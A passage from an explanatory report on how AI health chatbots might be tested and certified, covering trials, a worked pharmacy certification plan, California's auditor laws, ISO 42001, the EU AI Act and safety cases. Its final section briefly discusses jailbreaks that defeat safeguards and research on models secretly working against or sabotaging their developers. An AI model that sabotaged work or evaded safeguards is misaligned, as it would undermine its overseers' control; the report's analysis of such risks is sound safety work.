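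Some trial evidence supports UpDoc's approach, although the clearance did not rely on a trial. In 2023, researchers including Sharif Vakili, later UpDoc's chief executive, tested a voice program for insulin on 32 patients at Stanford. Half used a smart speaker that adjusted their dose according to a doctor's rule, and half received standard care. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the speaker and more than eight weeks with standard care. The program did not use a modern language model, so the trial supports the dosing method but provides little evidence about the new conversation system.

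Google researchers tested a broader task in 2026. Their chatbot AMIE interviewed 100 patients before appointments at a Boston clinic and suggested possible diagnoses. Doctors supervised every conversation and never had to stop one. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases. These results are encouraging for a first study with real patients, but the true share of conversations that doctors would need to stop could still be as high as 3%, and people who use a chatbot on their own will have no doctor supervising.

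MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot scheme called TEMPO lets participating companies sell their products without prior approval while they gather data from patients. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy by telephone with an AI voice. If patients improve, the company will need a comparison group to show that they would not have improved anyway.

### When members of the public use the chatbot

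Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether safety can be treated as a property of the model, as a certifier might assume from all these tests. Their study involved 1,298 members of the British public. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one about a young man who suddenly gets a terrible headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

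| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using one of the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a condition. Transcripts showed that participants often left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes misunderstood them or gave inconsistent advice. In other conversations, the model named a relevant condition but the participant did not include it in the final answer.

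The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than people did, so a certifier who tested the chatbot only with them would have been too optimistic.

The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out illnesses they did not have, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. But the study exposes two weaknesses in a certificate based on cases written by doctors. Those cases already contain the facts needed for an answer, and a real patient may not know which facts matter. The certificate also covers only the chatbot's answer, even though the harm depends on what the patient does next.

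A certifier should therefore test the model, the screen and the users together. If most people don't mention their other medicines, the maker can have the chatbot ask about them every time. Testing the model alone would never reveal this problem, because every written case would already list those medicines.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants a certificate for a chatbot that answers questions about ibuprofen and naproxen, two painkillers from the same class. The domain covers questions that adults ask about themselves, in English, in the chain's app. They can ask which of the two drugs to take, how much to take and when to stop. Questions about children, pregnancy or prescription drugs go to a pharmacist.

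Pharmacists and doctors first list the harms. Taking too much of either drug, or taking both together, can damage the stomach and kidneys. Either drug can cause serious bleeding when taken with a blood thinner such as warfarin. Some customers will already have a warning sign, such as black stools or chest pain, and need urgent care. The team turns this list into three kinds of dangerous answer and sets a limit for each.

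| Dangerous answer | Sampled conversations | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends more than the package maximum, or both drugs together | All conversations in the domain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Approves either drug for someone on a blood thinner | Customers with a blood thinner in their pharmacy record | 1 in 200 |
| Fails to send someone with a warning sign to urgent care | Conversations in which a customer reports one | 1 in 100 |

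The second sample comes from pharmacy records because customers may forget to mention a blood thinner. A chatbot that never asks about one will fail this test, although it might pass a test based on complete written cases. The records can omit prescriptions from other pharmacies, so the test probably misses some customers at risk.

To have 95% confidence in all three limits at once, the team allows a 1.67% chance of a mistaken pass on each. If it accepts no failures, it needs about 4,100 conversations for the first limit, 820 for the second and 410 for the third. But even a chatbot whose true failure rates were a tenth of the limits would have only a 29% chance of passing all three parts.

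The team can instead allow up to two failures in each part and use larger samples of about 7,750, 1,550 and 775 conversations. The chance that an unsafe chatbot passes stays the same, but the good chatbot now passes 87% of the time. The team has to choose this plan before it sees any results.

Two pharmacists read each conversation without seeing each other's verdicts, and a doctor settles disagreements. At two minutes a conversation, the pharmacists need about 670 hours. The organisers also mix in answers they know to be dangerous, use them to estimate how many dangerous answers the pharmacists miss, and raise the limits accordingly. The pharmacists count needless referrals as well, because a chatbot that sent every customer to hospital would pass all three parts.

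The third sample is the hardest to collect. If 1 customer in 500 reports a warning sign and the app has 10,000 conversations a week, finding 775 such conversations will take about nine months. Before launch, the team would have to use trained actors. The certificate should state this, since actors may describe symptoms more clearly than frightened customers.

If the chatbot passes and the pharmacists miss nothing, the claim would read as follows:

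"With 95% confidence, version 3.2, with its current instructions and filter, recommends an excessive dose or both drugs together in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with adult customers in English. It approves either drug for fewer than 1 in 200 customers with a blood thinner on record, and leaves fewer than 1 in 100 customers who report a listed warning sign without a referral."

A chatbot that meets this claim could still do a good deal of harm. At 10,000 conversations a week, it could give up to 10 answers with a dangerous dose. It could also miss about ten emergencies a year and, if 4% of customers take a blood thinner, make up to two wrong approvals a week. If the chain finds ten dangerous doses a week unacceptable, it can let a conventional program set the dose, as UpDoc does, and test whether the chatbot collects the right facts for that program.

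The claim covers the chatbot's answers but not what customers do with them. To test that, the chain could give 600 customers the same scenarios, have half use the chatbot and half use the package leaflet, and compare their decisions. If about 80% of each group chose correctly, the chain could measure the difference to within about six percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a problem as large as those found in the Oxford study, but not a small one.

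### How far narrowness helps

"Medical questions" would be a poor domain for such a certificate. HealthBench draws on doctors from 26 specialties, and its 5,000 conversations would give each specialty only about 190 if spread evenly. Even if every answer were safe, 190 conversations would rule out only failure rates above about 1.6% for a specialty. A single drug class is far more manageable, though even ibuprofen raises questions about the heart, kidneys, pregnancy and other medicines.

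Emergencies are still too rare to test in a narrow domain. Narrowing can even make them harder to find, since fewer heart attacks come up with a chatbot for painkillers than with one for all health questions. But it gives testers a shorter list of warning signs and a fixed response when one appears. UpDoc does not have to diagnose an unfamiliar symptom, because it stops and sends the patient to a doctor.

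Even inside a narrow domain, doctors disagree about what a good answer is. They will agree that 12 tablets are too many, but may disagree about whether someone with mild kidney disease can take ibuprofen for two days. A certifier can apply strict limits only to harms that almost all experts recognise, and report the disputed cases separately. UpDoc removes part of the disagreement by having the patient's own doctor choose the treatment plan. A narrow domain helps mainly because it lets people and conventional programs make the most dangerous decisions instead of the language model.

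### The general chatbots people already use

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health use a general-purpose one. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots. Their makers say the products are not for diagnosis or treatment, which matters because device law depends on intended use. A separate exemption for decision support does not cover chatbots for patients, because it requires a health professional who can check the reasons for a recommendation.

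Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a single marketing claim can change a product's legal status even when the technology stays the same. A company that declares a narrow medical use therefore has to meet requirements for testing, reporting and controlling changes, while a company whose general chatbot answers the same question can avoid those requirements with a disclaimer. Covington points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not resolve this, because it leaves open which functions count as devices.

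General chatbots may nevertheless give better answers than some specialised products. In 2025, researchers at New York University compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 1,000 items from a medical exam and HealthBench. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* reports the opposite result for another specialised assistant, DR.INFO, which scored 0.51 on HealthBench's hardest 1,000 conversations, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5. However, DR.INFO's developers ran that test. None of these scores estimates how often patients are harmed.

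A chatbot can give good answers on average and still make serious errors in emergencies. In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, 60 written cases in 16 variations each. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than doctors had. The researchers chose difficult cases, but the error rate is still high enough that a hospital should want a separate test of emergencies before recommending the service.

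It is still an open question whether a specialised product gives patients better advice than a general chatbot. A trial could answer it by randomly assigning patients with the same problem to one or the other and recording what they did and how their health turned out.

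## What laws and auditors certify now

Medical regulators approve a product for its intended use, but nobody appears to certify a general-purpose chatbot as safe on every topic. A company can truthfully advertise a registered auditor, a certified management system or a European conformity mark. A customer may mistake any of these for proof that the chatbot's answers are safe, but certifiers and regulators examine quite different things.

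| What someone certifies or approves | Example | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor | Registration in California | Whether any chatbot has passed an audit |
| The developer's procedures | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How often the chatbot fails |
| A product for one use | UpDoc's insulin app, or a hiring tool under the EU's AI Act | How the same model behaves in other uses |
| The model's behaviour | No general certificate, though some developers argue that a model will not cause one named harm | All other harms |

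### California's auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of them. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state's Government Operations Agency designates some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing methods to measure them.

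Under both laws, a covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, a 2025 law called SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and an auditor could check whether a developer follows the one it published. Measuring how often a pharmacy's chatbot recommends an excessive dose is probably not a covered audit, unless a state law requires controls on doses.

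An earlier draft of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), came closer to certifying the AI itself because its audit assessed whether a system "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law. Legislators replaced this with the wording about internal controls. A company could therefore get a clean audit report for following its procedures, even if nobody had measured its chatbot's failure rate.

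Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the same company. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Each report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

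An auditor must also describe to the state the basis for any claims about the accuracy or validity of its methods, and the agency will publish that description, apart from trade secrets. A buyer could then look up, for example, what supports an auditor's claim that its automated judge grades answers accurately. However, the auditor gives the audit report itself to the audited company, and neither law requires the company to publish it. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but not on the results of each audit.

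Registration does not mean state approval under either law. The register must carry a notice that California does not endorse the auditors on it, and SB 813 requires a similar notice about AI systems.

### What is voluntary and what it is worth in court

SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before it releases a chatbot, but another California law, SB 1119, requires child-safety audits. If such an audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, it also falls under AB 1405, and the auditor will have to register from 2029.

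A child safety audit covers a group of users rather than a topic, so it can apply to a general-purpose chatbot. But passing one could mean several things. An auditor might confirm that the company has a procedure for handling suicidal messages, or measure how often the chatbot fails to follow it. Only the measurement supports a claim that the failure rate is below some limit, so a parent would need to know which check the auditor did.

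SB 813 offers companies a modest legal benefit for undergoing a voluntary audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a company that ignored the findings, since the report would show that the company knew about the problem.

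The original bill offered much more. The law firm Pillsbury describes a version in which private bodies would certify AI models and applications. Certified developers would gain an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves the facts behind it. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff could try to rebut. Another draft would have created a state commission on AI standards and, according to a California Assembly analysis, allowed auditors to assess a system against an "advanced safety standard".

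Legislators removed the commission and the state standards on 24 August 2026. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the changes but still considered it premature for one state to create its own IVO framework. Some summaries still describe the commission, including GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which lists its last check as 15 September.

The enacted law's weaker legal benefit is easier to justify with the available evidence. The original bill could have let a certificate based on a few thousand prompts protect a developer from a claim about a question nobody tested, whereas under the enacted law a court can ask what the audit covered. But companies have less reason to pay for an audit that may not help them, so fewer may volunteer.

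### Earlier deadlines and tougher proposals

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
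| Stop unregistered people from conducting covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Auditors may therefore be able to register 13 months before they have to. A company that hires an "AI auditor" in 2028 should check the register, because the title will not guarantee that the auditor is on it.

The order also asked for advice on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November. As UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains, the report proposes mandatory state standards. Licensed IVOs would turn these standards into test procedures and send their unredacted findings to regulators. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would need independent testing during training,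 development and deployment, and the state could order a dangerous model to shut down in an emergency. None of these proposals is binding unless the legislature passes new laws.

The report also suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies. At present a company can choose and pay its own IVO, as long as the fee is at market rates and does not depend on the result. An auditor therefore cannot earn a bonus for a favourable report, but may still worry about losing the next contract. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

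Auditors can also depend on a developer for access and computing power. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free for its models. The figure comes from *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press report on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813. METR did the work with a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. Few auditors could afford to repeat the investigation without OpenAI's help, though none of this shows that METR's findings were wrong.

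### Certificates for a company's management

A developer can get a certificate for how it manages AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews it uses to control its work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certifier examines the management system, usually grants a certificate for three years and checks the system again every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received a certificate.

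If the pharmacy chain applies, the certifier might ask where staff record wrong doses, what they did about the last one, and what triggers a new test when the model changes. These questions are useful because a company without such procedures may keep relying on tests of an old version.

But the standard sets no maximum failure rate. If the pharmacy decided that 1 wrong dose in 100 conversations was acceptable, documented its reasons and reviewed the decision on schedule, it might satisfy much of the standard with a dangerous chatbot. A good certifier would probably challenge that decision, but would not normally read thousands of conversations to measure how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose. A company can also limit the certificate to certain products or departments, so a buyer has to check whether the certificate covers the chatbot.

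California plans something similar for companies that sell AI to the state. Mondaq's *Executive Order N-5-26* describes a March 2026 order that directs state agencies to write certification criteria for these vendors. The vendors would have to "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" on illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights. Although the order calls this certification, vendors would be vouching for themselves, and an agency would still have to test whether a vendor's chatbot is biased.

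### The EU's two tracks

The European Union's AI Act treats a system with a risky purpose differently from the general model inside it. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. It can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside approval. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check it against requirements for risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security, in a process called a conformity assessment.

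A company that sells a chatbot for interviewing and ranking job applicants has to state this purpose and the chatbot's level of accuracy in the instructions. The company then checks the system itself, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules. For most uses on the list, no outside body has to check the work, so a CE mark on the hiring chatbot would usually be its maker's declaration and not an independent certificate. An outside body may have to examine biometric systems, such as face recognition, and it examines regulated products if the law for that product already requires this.

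The assessment does not cover other uses of the same model. A general chatbot's provider may tell customers not to use it for hiring. If an employer does so anyway and this makes the chatbot a high-risk system, the employer can take on the provider's legal duties. This rule puts the duties on the organisation that knows about the new use, but a small employer may not realise that it has become a provider.

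EU legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the hiring company can carry out the assessment, but the Act does not require it to.

The second track applies to general-purpose models and has been in force since August 2025. Developers must document a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

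A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Those who sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer, but it does not issue a certificate, so a developer that complies with the Act cannot say that the EU has found its chatbot safe.

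### A law that turns on the topic

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish details of the procedure. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

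A chatbot in a video game is exempt only if it is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other subjects unrelated to the game. If an innkeeper in a fantasy game has 200 prewritten lines, the maker can read them all and confirm that the exemption applies. But when a language model writes the lines, a player who says he hates school might get a long, sympathetic conversation about it.

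The exemption depends on what the chatbot *cannot* do. Tests can show that a chatbot fails this condition, but they can't prove that it meets it. In OffTopicEval, even the best models answered some questions outside their domain, and a game company's filter would have to stop every such answer to meet the condition literally. A court may accept less. A company that lost the exemption could still offer the game, but it would have to follow the same rules as other operators if the innkeeper also met the definition of a companion.

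The wording also causes a problem when a player tells the innkeeper that he wants to die. The safest response is to step out of the story and give him a crisis line, but a company might fear that this counts as discussing self-harm and that it would lose the exemption. It could avoid the problem by having a separate program detect the message and display a fixed notice, so the innkeeper says nothing about the subject.

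### Safety cases for one named harm

SB 243 limits a chatbot's topics to keep it out of certain conversations. A developer can also leave the topics open and limit the safety claim to one harm. The developer would then write a safety case to show that a general-purpose model will not cause that harm more often than a stated limit, whatever users ask about.

Suppose a developer claims that its new chatbot will cause less than one additional successful cyberattack on a hospital per year by unskilled attackers (an invented figure). The safety case breaks this claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

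| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Without the chatbot, 500 unskilled people try each year and one succeeds | Police records and expert estimates |
| With a version that has no safeguards, ten would succeed | A trial in which novices attack a copy of a hospital network |
| The safeguards stop 19 out of 20 attackers from getting this help | Experts who try to bypass them and record how long it takes |
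| Two jailbreaks a year become public, and the developer blocks each within a week | Monitoring records and drills |

Without safeguards, the chatbot would add nine attacks a year. If only 1 attacker in 20 gets past the safeguards, it adds 9/20, or 0.45. During the two weeks a year when a public jailbreak works, everyone can get past them, and the rate rises to nine a year again. The total is

(50/52) × 0.45 + (2/52) × 9 = 0.78 additional attacks a year

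This is below the limit, but if the developer took two weeks to block each jailbreak, the total would be about 1.1 and the claim would fail. The developer therefore has to keep measuring its response time after release.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, published a worked example of this kind in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In it, a hypothetical developer measures how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate the remaining risk. Other safety cases argue that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested in 2025 whether leading models could secretly work against their developers, and found no worrying levels of the skills needed to do so. Such an argument no longer holds when a more capable model arrives,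 and the developer then has to show that its safeguards work.

Developers have begun to use these arguments in real decisions. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 requires a safety case review before the public release of a model that reaches certain dangerous capability levels. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report, structured much like a safety case, on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work on its own initiative. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

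Critics have long warned that people who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is, an objection Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made in 2011. She had a strong example in the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer that has spent billions on a model has at least as strong a motive to conclude that the model is safe.

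Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", to make their writers concentrate on what could go wrong. Defenders of safety cases for AI add that an outside reviewer should try to refute each step. METR's review shows that this can work, but Anthropic had invited the review. A regulator would need the power to demand the evidence and reject the case.

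Many of the numbers in a safety case are also guesses. Nobody knows how many attackers would give up after an hour of refusals. In the hospital example, if the safeguards stopped 9 out of 10 attackers instead of 19 out of 20, the total would rise from 0.78 to 1.2 attacks a year and the claim would fail. The written argument at least lets a reviewer find this weak point, whereas a single grade for "safety" hides it, but the developer still has to find better evidence or accept that the claim is unsupported.

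A developer who limits a safety claim to one harm doesn't have to test every topic, but still has to test many, because an attacker targeting a hospital might ask only about networks, passwords and backups without ever mentioning the hospital.

A regulator could ask for several safety cases for the same model. The EU's code of practice names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these covers dosing errors, so a developer with an excellent safety case for each risk still could not tell the pharmacy how often its chatbot recommends a wrong dose of ibuprofen.
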